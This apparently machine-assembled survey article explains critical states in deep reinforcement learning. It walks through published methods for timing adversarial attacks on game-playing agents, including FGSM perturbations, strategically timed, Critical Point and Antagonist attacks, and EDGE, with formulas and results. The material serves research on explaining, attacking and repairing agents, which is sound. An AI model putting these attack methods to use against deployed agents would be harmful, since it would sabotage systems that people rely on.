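# Using critical states to attack or repair deep reinforcement learning agents

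## How a reinforcement learning agent works and why some states matter more than others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. It acts, receives numerical rewards for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used the method to master Go and StarCraft II, control robots and fine-tune large language models. The agent's skill is stored in the network's numerical weights, and inspecting them seldom explains why it won or lost. Since 2017, some researchers, working mostly with games and simulators, have therefore focused on the narrower problem of identifying the few moments in an episode that decided the result. Someone who knew those moments could interfere when it would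 harm the agent most, or return to them and fix the mistake.

### States, actions and returns

The video game Pong is simple enough to show all the parts. A ball bounces between two paddles, and a player scores when the other misses the ball. In the usual research version, the agent moves one paddle and a simple rule-based program moves the other.

Play advances in numbered time steps. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the subject, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. In Pong, the state includes the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. A single frame of the screen is only an observation because it shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so agents usually receive several recent frames. Many papers use "state" for both. The difference matters for security because an attacker may be able to alter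 what the agent sees without changing the game's state.

At each step the agent takes an action: up, down or stay. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one complete run of the task, here one game, and a record of an episode lists its states, actions and rewards in order. The reward in Pong is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at every other step. The return is the total over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

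G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that the agent wins 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

Rewards in Pong are rare and delayed. The agent receives −1 when the ball passes its paddle, several steps after the wrong move. The reward does not show which move caused the miss, so finding it requires an additional measure.

### Values and advantages

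The standard measures are averages over what may happen next. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual definitions:

- The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that.
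- The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). It measures how much better or worse one action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

V(s) is the average of the Q values, each weighted by the probability that the policy assigns to the action.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an agent playing a single point of Pong, without discounting, wins the point 80% of the time after returning the ball. The expected return just after a hit is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. While the ball flies away, all three actions have this value. Now suppose the ball is about to arrive just above the paddle, so that only "up" will reach it. If the policy picks "up" 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time, the state value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.44.

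| Action | Q, ball flying away | Advantage | Q, ball arriving | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.16 |
| Stay | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −1.44 |
| Down | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −1.44 |

The right move has an advantage of only 0.16, because V already includes the agent's 90% chance of making it. A wrong move has an advantage of −1.44, nine times as far from zero.

Some algorithms learn Q and pick the action with the highest value. Others adjust the policy directly, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which most of the methods in later sections use for training. In PPO, as described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the agent repeatedly collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then makes several passes of updates on that batch. These updates raise the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage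 and lower the probability of the rest. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value in one round, say 20%, because larger changes based on the same data can ruin a working policy.

### What makes a state critical

A critical state is one in which the agent's choice of action strongly affects the episode's final result. A critical step is the time step at which such a state occurs in a particular recorded episode.

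Pong shows why some states matter more than others. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method that learns where random actions do no harm, describes the moments after the agent has hit the ball towards its opponent. For a few steps, random moves will probably do no harm, because the agent's paddle cannot change the ball's path and the opponent is following the ball. In the last steps before the ball reaches the agent's own paddle, random moves will probably make the agent miss and lose the point.

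People identify critical states in much the same way. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed participants six Pong positions. The participants agreed that only two were critical, and in the other four the paddle had plenty of time to reach the ball. In the paper's driving example, an autonomous car on a highway with no vehicle nearby can speed up, slow down or drift sideways a little with little consequence, but it has to brake if the vehicle directly in front brakes hard.

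This idea is easy to express with Q values. Huang and colleagues wanted to help people judge when to trust a robot. They subtracted the average Q value across all actions in a state from the highest one, and counted the state as critical if the gap exceeded a threshold. In the table above, the gap is 0 while the ball flies away and about 1.07 when it arrives. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) instead uses the variance of Q across actions. Both methods measure how much the expected outcome depends on which action the agent chooses.

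A state can be bad without being critical. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) considers a car whose collision is already imminent. Every action then has a similar value because none will change much, and the decision that mattered came earlier. Criticality depends on the spread of the Q values. V measures only how good the agent's situation is, so a low V is a poor guide to where an episode went wrong.

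Whether a state counts as critical also depends on which actions are considered. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even an empty, straight road would be critical if we include the possibility of a driver suddenly wrenching the wheel, because the car may hit a wall. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps judged by the agent's current behaviour. This suits a developer, who cares about mistakes the agent might really make. It is less suitable for an attacker who can force any action, since they could cause a crash even on the empty road.

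Which states are critical also depends on the agent. Q is calculated as if the agent follows its own policy after the action in question, so an agent that recovers well from a bad position will have fewer critical states than a clumsy one in the same game. A list of critical states is therefore specific to an agent and its task, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same after retraining.

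Knowing that a state is critical is not the same as knowing what to do there. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this to a driving lesson. As the car approaches an obstacle, the teacher tells the student to watch out, but not whether to slow down or steer left or right. If the car hits the obstacle, the student at least knows which decision to reconsider.

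### Two kinds of explanation

One common kind of explanation shows which parts of an observation drove a single action, typically with a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen that marks the pixels the action depended on. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) made saliency videos for six Atari games, including Pong, by altering the image and measuring the effect on the agent. Such a map can show that a Pong agent was tracking the ball, even in a frame where the paddle's movement made no difference to the game.

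The other kind of explanation covers a whole episode and identifies the time steps that decided the result. It gives every step an importance score, so the steps can be ranked. In Pong, the frames with the ball close to the agent's paddle should rank highest. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues call the first kind feature-level and the second state-level. State-level explanations identify the critical states that the attacks and repairs build on.

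This second kind is still a small field. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 176 works that explain an agent's policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of play. Four of those 13 look for the most important elements of the sequence. The count slightly understates the field, since Saulières files some work on critical states under policies, where the states summarise an agent's behaviour for human readers. Even so, most of the evidence on attack and repair comes from a handful of methods.

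### What an attacker or a developer can reach

The trained agent that somebody explains, attacks or repairs is the target agent, and under attack it is the victim. What anyone can do with its critical states depends on their access to it. Five sorts of access matter here:

- Network weights. Whoever holds the weights can work out how a small change in the input would change the action, and can retrain the network. Security researchers call this white-box access.
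- Action queries. Here one can submit an observation and see which action comes back, with no view of the inside (black-box access). StateMask needs only this and the agent's observations, plus an environment in which to try out random actions.
- Recorded episodes. These may be the easiest thing to obtain, since watching the agent play can be enough. The drawback, which the survey by Cheng and colleagues notes, is that an explanation built from recordings depends on their quality and cannot properly judge states that never occur in them.
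- Control of the action channel. This is the power to replace the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. It makes an action attack possible, and it also permits the most direct test of whether a state is critical: force a random action there and see what happens to the return.
- Simulator resets. A reset restarts the simulator from a chosen state instead of the normal start, so that a developer can let the agent practise one difficult moment many times over. The physical world rarely offers this.

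A developer working in simulation normally has all five. An outsider may have only recordings. Control of the action channel is a strong assumption, because someone who can override the agent at will can do plenty of damage without any explanation of its behavior. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts published attacks by the component they disturb and finds that most target the state side, which includes what the agent observes, while relatively few target its actions or rewards.

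Does knowing the critical states help an attacker make the victim agent fail, and with fewer interventions than otherwise needed? And does it help a developer patch the agent, which means correcting its errors by changing its behaviour at or around those states?

Both questions require comparison with a random control, which applies the same attack or repair at randomly chosen states. Random moves during a tenth of a Pong game may lower the agent's score whenever they occur, and extra training may improve an agent whichever states it starts from. Only the difference between the two results is due to the explanation.

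## 2017 to 2020: timed attacks, and critical states as an aid to human trust

Two groups of researchers began measuring which moments matter at about the same time, and they arrived at nearly the same formulas despite having opposite aims. Security researchers wanted to make an agent fail while interfering as little as possible. Researchers who study how people work with robots and other agents wanted a short sample of an agent's behaviour that would help someone judge whether to trust it.

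### From every frame to some frames

The attacks of this period are observation attacks, which change what the agent sees, but not the game itself, so that the agent chooses a worse action. They use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers had found such inputs for image classifiers by 2013. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents playing Atari games from the screen have the same weakness. Sandy Huang, its first author, also led the 2018 study of trust and critical states.

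They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker treats the agent's preferred action as the right one and works out, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would weaken that preference. Every pixel then shifts by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image and J is a loss that grows as the preferred action becomes less likely. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each pixel to raise that loss. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit colour, so a person would see no difference between the two frames. The weakness appeared in all four games and with all three training algorithms tested. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker had no access to the victim's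 weights and computed the changes on a different network trained for the same game.

This attack changed every frame, which makes it easier to detect. In Pong it is also largely wasted effort, since the ball spends much of its time out of the agent's reach. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, asked how many of the frames an attacker needs. They used FGSM against one Pong agent and compared three schedules:

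- Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as the full attack. This saves computation, but still alters every frame.
- Perturbing only when the agent's own estimate of the state value V exceeded 1.4 was very effective. Kos and Song reasoned that a high V means that the agent is close to scoring.

The value rule used about 120 perturbations per episode and the every-tenth-frame schedule used about 125, yet the value rule did far more damage. Because the budgets were so close, the difference must come from which frames the attacker chose. Of the attack experiments from these years, this one comes closest to having a random control.

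This comparison is still not a clean test of critical states. Perturbing every tenth frame gives the agent nine unperturbed frames to recover, whereas a threshold on V probably selects runs of neighbouring frames, so some of the gain may come from perturbing several frames in a row. V is also an odd guide to critical states. In the Pong example from the previous section, V is 0.6 while the ball flies away and 0.44 when it arrives, so a threshold between the two would select the moment when the ball is flying away and an attack is harmless.

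### The strategically timed attack

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned timing into an explicit problem. The attacker has an attack budget, a limit on the number of time steps at which they may interfere, and wants to choose the steps that cost the agent the most reward. An episode of L steps allows 2^L different schedules, and each interference changes everything the agent sees afterwards. An exact solution is out of reach, so Lin and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb based on how strongly the agent prefers one action:

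c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The attacker interferes whenever c(s) is at least a threshold β, so a higher β means fewer attacks. In the Pong example, c(s) is 0.85 when the ball arrives. If the agent picks all three actions equally often, c(s) is 0. Agents trained with deep Q-networks (DQN) have Q values in place of probabilities, so the attacker first converts these into a probability distribution with softmax.

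When the rule's condition is met, the attacker looks for a small perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. In the paper's Pong example, the ball was close to the paddle at step 84, and the perturbation changed the agent's move from up to down, so it missed the ball. At step 25, when the ball was far away, a perturbation did the agent no harm.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack in five Atari games, against agents trained with DQN or with A3C, a method that learns a policy and a value estimate together. On average, interfering at 25% of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as interfering at every step. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

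So three quarters of the interference was unnecessary. It is less clear whether the rule chose the right times to attack, because Lin and colleagues did not test the same number of attacks at random times. Kos and Song's result suggests that random timing would have done worse, but only for Pong. A later paper, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose attack selects steps by the predicted loss of Q value, does include random step selection as a baseline.

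The same 2017 paper also describes the enchanting attack, which tries to steer the agent into a state the attacker has chosen. The attacker trains a model to predict future video frames, samples 2,000 action sequences, and repeatedly refines them towards those that end nearest the target. The attacker then perturbs the agent's input so that it takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new state. With targets fewer than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. The targets were states reached by random play, so the experiment measured control over the agent more than harm to it.

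### A few pixels in a few frames

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) limited the attacker to black-box access to the agent's action probabilities and let it change only a few pixels, and only in selected frames.

For the timing they used entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability across the m available actions:

ζ(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log m

The entropy ζ is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the agent is nearly certain. The attacker strikes when ζ falls below a threshold, on the assumption that a wrong move does more damage when the agent is confident. In Pong, entropy was low when the ball was near the paddle and high when it was far away. A genetic algorithm then searched for pixel positions and values that would change the agent's chosen action, keeping the better candidates and recombining them.

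The team tested agents from four training algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, changing one pixel out of 7,056 in the selected frames cut the score by more than half for all four agents. In Q*bert, changing two pixels per frame cut the DQN agent's score from about 10,000 to 0. In the most striking result, changing one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of an average 535-frame game, cut the Breakout DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7.

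Breakout is easy to attack in this way. The agent loses one of its five lives each time it misses the ball, and the game ends when they are gone, so a few errors can remove most of the score. The PPO agent also lost a large part of its score in Breakout, but that took 27 frames. These experiments also lacked a random control, since Qu and colleagues varied the entropy threshold but did not test an equal number of randomly chosen frames.

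### Predicting the damage before attacking

Preference and entropy both describe how sure the agent is now, but neither measures what a wrong action would lead to. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this objection to the strategically timed attack in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* and proposed two alternatives.

Their Critical Point Attack looks a few steps into the future, as a chess player does before choosing a move:

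1. Before the attack, the attacker trains a prediction model that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The training data, about 20 million frames, came from the agent's own training process.
2. At each step t, the attacker uses this model and the agent's policy to predict where the agent will be M steps later if nobody interferes.
3. The attacker then considers the possible sequences of N forced actions, with N no larger than M, and predicts the state at step t + M for each one. After the forced actions, the simulated agent goes back to following its own policy.
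4. A function T gives each predicted state a danger score. The estimated damage is the difference between the two scores, |T(s′) − T(s)|, where s′ is the predicted state after the attack and s is the predicted state without it.
5. If a sequence's estimated damage exceeds a threshold Δ, the attacker perturbs the next N observations so that the agent carries out that sequence. Otherwise the attacker waits one step and starts again from step 2.

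Someone who knows the task has to define T, the measure of damage. For the driving simulator TORCS, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the road. For Pong and Breakout, they multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball was heading for the agent's side. They also tried using the game's reward, but predictions of reward became inaccurate over longer horizons.

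In TORCS, one forced steering action was enough to cause a crash. The attacker compared 200 steering angles at each step and predicted the car's position three steps ahead. In the paper's example, the attacker predicted at step 36 that no angle would cause enough damage, so it did nothing. At step 64 it found one that would, with the danger expected at step 67. When the team checked such predictions against actual simulator runs, the method identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

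The Antagonist Attack does not need a hand-written T. A second network, the antagonist, takes each state as input and outputs a number p and a target action. If p exceeds 0.5 and some of the attack budget remains, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the target action. The antagonist learns when to interfere and which wrong action to induce through reinforcement learning over many episodes. Its reward is the victim's reward multiplied by −1.

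The table shows how many steps Sun and colleagues needed to attack in each environment. The last four are bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Environment | Critical Point Attack | Antagonist Attack | Strategically timed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| InvertedPendulum | – | 2 | – |
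| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |
| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |

The attack on HalfCheetah took five steps, although the paper's abstract gives "fewer than 5 steps" for the four MuJoCo tasks. A survey from the same year, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the abstract's figure.

In Pong and Breakout, these numbers are the steps needed to make the agent miss the ball or lose one life, so they are not directly comparable with the 25% of a whole episode in the 2017 experiments. When Sun and colleagues ran the strategically timed attack, it needed only 9% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. The low counts also leave out preparation. Most of the work happens before the episode begins, when the attacker collects 20 million frames or trains an antagonist for 8 million frames on each MuJoCo task.

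The TORCS comparison is the most informative because it shows why the two timing rules differ. The strategically timed attack needs discrete actions to compare, so the comparison used another driving agent, trained with seven steering positions. The Critical Point Attack tended to strike near a corner, where the car was unstable. The strategically timed attack often struck on the straight, where the agent strongly preferred one action because it could collect more reward there, but a wrong move did little lasting harm. An agent's confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of a critical state, and the attacker who relied on it used about 80 interventions when one would have been enough.

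### Showing people the moments that matter

In 2018, two teams used similar measures to help people judge agents. Watching an agent for hours is tedious, and most of what it does reveals little about its skill. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an automatic highlights reel. Their algorithm gives each state an importance score:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five highest-scoring moments, each in a 40-state clip that includes the play around it. A gap between clips prevents overlap. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already chosen, so that the summary does not fill up with nearly identical moments.

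Amir and Amir tested the HIGHLIGHTS reels on three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they picked the better one. The summaries were HIGHLIGHTS reels, the first clips of play, or random clips. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent.

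A second experiment with 48 people gave a stronger result. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The diverse version helped most with the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, even though they chose correctly more often.

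Amir and Amir also identified two weaknesses in the formula. In a task with many possible actions, one absurd action, such as wrenching the steering wheel on an empty road, can make almost any state look important. The Q values are the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained agent may miss moments that a person would consider dangerous.

The driving and Pong work by Huang and colleagues in 2018 aimed to help people decide whether to use a robot at all, and when to take over from it. They offered two definitions of a critical state. One uses the gap between the highest and the average Q value, which Jacq, Ferret and colleagues later developed into a closely related measure, the lazy gap, in *Lazy-MDPs*. Under the other, which uses only the policy, a state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities falls below a threshold. Apart from the division by log m, Qu and colleagues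 used the same rule a year later to choose frames to attack.

The entropy rule depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce an agent that is almost certain of its action in every state, which would make them all critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing too much return. Even then, they found the Q values more reliable, because an agent can appear random by varying among actions that have the same effect.

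Their first study, with 72 people, used hand-made sets of critical states from Pong. A wrong action in one of these states sharply reduced people's trust. People reacted much less when the set omitted a critical state or included a harmless one. Almost half the participants who had seen only correct behaviour still chose to take control at a critical moment.

The second study used two real driving agents and 60 people. The better agent crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, so their overall records were hard to tell apart, but the worse agent failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states from each agent. Of the other two groups, one saw a one-minute drive and the other saw randomly chosen states, to approximate what a person would see while watching the agent over time. Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly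 more often from the worse agent than from the better one. They also tended to favour the better agent in the questionnaires, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Both teams compared their chosen states with random ones, which most attack papers of the time did not do. But their evidence is about human judgement, so it does not show that interfering at those states would harm an agent more than interfering at random ones, or that practising them would improve it more.

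### Two lines of work that had not met

The overlap between the formulas is easiest to see in the worked Pong example, if we assume that the agent picks its three actions equally often while the ball flies away:

| Measure | Used by | Purpose | Ball flying away | Ball arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State value V | Kos and Song | Attack | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Highest minus lowest action probability | Lin and colleagues | Attack | 0 | 0.85 |
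| Normalised entropy (low means critical) | Qu and colleagues | Attack | 1 | 0.36 |
| Highest minus lowest Q | Amir and Amir | Explanation | 0 | 1.6 |
| Highest minus average Q | Huang and colleagues | Explanation | 0 | 1.07 |

All but the first identify the arriving ball. Yet neither of the 2018 explanation papers cites the attack literature, even though Sandy Huang and Pieter Abbeel had worked on both subjects.

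The attackers chose when to attack using the agent's own outputs or models built for the purpose. None of the attacks above used a method designed to explain the agent. The nearest exception is a 2020 attack by Jieyu Lin and colleagues on teams of cooperating agents, which used saliency to guide changes to the state, according to the survey by Cheng and colleagues. Saliency helps an attacker decide what to alter, but not when to attack.

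Repair had advanced even less. Kos and Song made their Pong agent more resistant to FGSM by retraining it on perturbed images, but they perturbed every frame rather than only the critical ones. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a person could take the wheel at a critical moment, which might prevent a crash but would not change the agent's policy.

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) came closer to repair. In it, a trained agent gave a beginner a limited amount of advice. The teacher used the same importance score as HIGHLIGHTS, which Torrey and Taylor credit to earlier work by Clouse. In one version, the student announced its next action, and the teacher gave advice only when the state was important and the action was wrong. In Mountain Car and Pac-Man, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. But the student was still learning,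 and the method needs a teacher that already knows the right action. A developer whose finished agent keeps failing usually has no such teacher. EDGE (2021) used an explanation of a trained agent both to time attacks and to correct the agent's mistakes.

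## 2021: EDGE uses one explanation to attack, patch and defend

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined the two lines of work. They trained a model to predict from a recorded episode whether the agent had won, and used that model's weights to rank the time steps. They used the ranking to decide when to force bad moves on the agent, where to search for better moves, and when to hide a hostile opponent from it.

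### From recordings to a ranking of time steps

EDGE explains an agent's behavior using only recordings of the states, the agent's actions and the final reward, without access to the agent's network, Q values or action probabilities. It needs many recordings, and Guo and colleagues trained it on between 21,500 and 31,900 episodes of each of their three main games.

One game was Pong, where an episode covered a single point. The other two were contests between simulated humanoid robots in MuJoCo. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick-And-Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. The target agents were the Pong player, the runner and the kicker. Guo and colleagues padded every episode to 200 steps so that the model could process them together.

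The model has three stages:

1. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary forward, takes the state and action at each step t. It outputs a short vector hₜ, four numbers long in Pong and eight in the robot games. A small second network turns the vector from the last step into e, a summary of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process turns these vectors into a single number fₜ for each step.
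3. A linear layer multiplies each step's number by a weight and adds up the results to predict the final reward.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines how similar two inputs are. EDGE uses a common one:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

The kernel is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the learned matrix Θ. EDGE adds two Gaussian processes, each with its own kernel. One compares individual steps within and between episodes, using hₜ, and the other compares whole episodes, using e. Guo and colleagues added the episode-level process because games by the same agent tend to resemble one another, and the sequence models they compared with EDGE treat each game separately. In Pong and Kick-And-Defend, the recordings formed two clusters based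 on the learned similarities, one of wins and one of losses.

The last stage provides the explanation. For an episode of T steps, the predicted reward is:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

Suppose an episode has three steps with outputs 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 2. The predicted result is 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.85, and step 3 ranks first because it has the largest weight. When the result is a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each and converts the two totals into probabilities. A penalty during training pushes unimportant weights towards zero.

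Training such a model exactly would be far too slow, because a Gaussian process compares every data point with every other, and 31,900 episodes of 200 steps contain 6.38 million steps. EDGE therefore compares the steps with a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points: 100 in Pong and 600 in the robot games. Training adjusts all the parts together to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the recorded results:

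log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y|f)] − KL[q(u)‖p(u)]

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the model when its estimates q(u) at the reference points move too far from the Gaussian process's starting assumptions p(u).

EDGE assigns each weight to a step number rather than a state, so step 57 has the same weight whether the ball is next to the paddle or at the far end of the court. Guo and colleagues call this a global explanation. To explain a particular episode, they suggest adding the steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones. They also built a version in which a small network calculates new weights for each episode, but its explanations were slightly less faithful to the agent. The attack, the patch and the defence all used the fixed weights.

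EDGE predicted the result correctly in 99.2% to 99.9% of test episodes. This accuracy is easier to reach because the model's input is the whole episode, and the end of a Pong point shows who missed the ball. In one lost point, EDGE gave the most weight to the last few steps, as the agent missed. Some of those steps may have come too late for any move to help. A large weight means that a step helps predict the result, even if a different action there would not have changed it.

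Saulières distinguishes EDGE, which learns a predictor, from methods that calculate importance directly from the environment's rules. One such method, from *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024), can measure a step's importance for various outcomes, whereas EDGE considers only the final reward. But the 2024 method requires knowing how the environment responds to each action, which an outsider with recordings may not know.

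Guo and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare EDGE's highlighted steps with saliency maps. Twenty-one found EDGE more helpful for understanding why an agent had won or lost. EDGE was not clearly better for telling a well-trained agent from one overfitted to a single opponent. With EDGE, 11 of 15 people succeeded, compared with 10 of 15 with saliency maps.

### The fidelity test

To find out whether the top-ranked steps affect the result, Guo and colleagues intervened in recorded episodes. Changing one action in a recording and leaving the rest as they were would produce an impossible game, since every later state depends on that action. Their fidelity test therefore plays the episode again in the simulator:

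1. Take the K highest-ranked steps and find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length l.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Force the agent to take random actions for l steps.
4. Let the agent finish the episode with its own policy, and record d, the change in the final reward.

The fidelity score compares the length of the run with the size of the change:

score = ln(l/T) − ln(|d|/d_max)

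Here d_max is the largest change in reward that the game allows. If the run covers 10% of the episode and causes half the maximum change, the score is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −1.61. A run of the same length that causes only 5% of the maximum change scores +0.69, which is worse because lower scores are better. Cheng and colleagues later reversed the sign for *StateMask*, so higher scores are better there.

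The score depends only on the ratio of the two percentages, so a run of 5% that causes a quarter of the maximum change also scores −1.61, although it does half as much damage. The formula also has no finite value when the result does not change, which must often happen in a game that the agent either wins or loses. In such a game, an intermediate change, such as half the maximum, makes sense only as an average over many replays.

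Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with four other ways to rank the steps, each of which also learns to predict the final reward:

- Rudder trains a recurrent network and divides its predicted reward among the steps.
- The saliency method trains a similar network and measures how strongly the prediction depends on each step. The team tried six versions and used the one with the best fidelity.
- Attention adds a layer that weights each step before the network makes its prediction.
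- Rationale Net selects some of the steps and predicts the reward from those.

Attention and Rationale Net apply their weights at the input, and earlier research had found that such weights can misrepresent what the rest of the network relies on. EDGE avoids this problem by applying its weights directly before the prediction. EDGE had the best fidelity score in all three games at every value of K. It also did better than ranking states by the agent's own state value V, which identifies critical states poorly.

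None of the comparisons used a randomly chosen run of the same length. The test therefore shows that EDGE's ranking was better than the other four, but not how much any of them improved on chance. It also leaves out every top-ranked step outside the longest run, a limitation that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Random moves at thirty fixed steps

For the attack, Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 episodes that the target agent had won and found the 30 step numbers that were most often critical. In new games, they forced the agent to take a random action at each of those steps, which make up 15% of the padded episode. They played 500 games before and after the attack, and repeated the experiment three times.

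This attack changes the agent's actions, so it needs much more access than the explanation does. Guo and colleagues present it as an alternative to perturbing the agent's observations, which they call physically unrealistic.

The table shows the average change in the victim's win rate, in percentage points. The results for 10 steps come from the supplement to *EDGE*.

| Game | Steps attacked | Rudder | Saliency | Attention | Rationale Net | EDGE |
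|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | −4.3 | −12.3 | −5.6 | −13.2 | −61.9 |
| Pong | 30 | −19.9 | −30.3 | −25.3 | −29.2 | −65.5 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10 | −9.7 | −6.4 | −7.6 | −3.5 | −9.6 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30 | −32.5 | −29.3 | −33.9 | −30.0 | −35.1 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 | −6.6 | −6.0 | −5.9 | −2.4 | −8.7 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30 | −21.8 | −37.9 | −41.2 | −7.1 | −43.5 |

The attack succeeded most clearly in Pong. The agent lost 62 points when it made random moves at ten steps chosen by EDGE, and at most 13 when another method chose the steps. Randomizing 20 more steps chosen by EDGE took away less than 4 more points, so EDGE had evidently found the few moments that decide a rally.

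The results from the robot games are much less convincing. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, all five methods cut the win rate by 29 to 35 points at 30 steps, and EDGE's lead was statistically significant only over Rationale Net. Perhaps any 30 random moves would trip the runner, but the paper does not include a random control that would have shown this. In Kick-And-Defend, the choice of steps clearly mattered, because Rationale Net's 30 steps lowered the kicker's win rate by only 7 points. EDGE's lead over attention in that game was small and not significant.

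In Kick-And-Defend, attacking the first ten steps in EDGE's ranking caused a loss of 8.7 points, and attacking the next ten raised the total loss to 33.4. If the ranking were precise, the first ten should have done the most harm. The next ten may have done more because a humanoid robot can recover from a few bad moves but not from a longer series. If so, no single step is very critical, and the attacker has to interfere for a while wherever they begin.

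A successful attack may add little to the evidence from the fidelity test. Both force random actions at the top-ranked steps and measure the loss of reward, so an explanation that does well in one should do well in the other. Guo and colleagues reply that the fidelity test replays the episodes that the method has explained, while the attack applies a summary of those explanations to new games.

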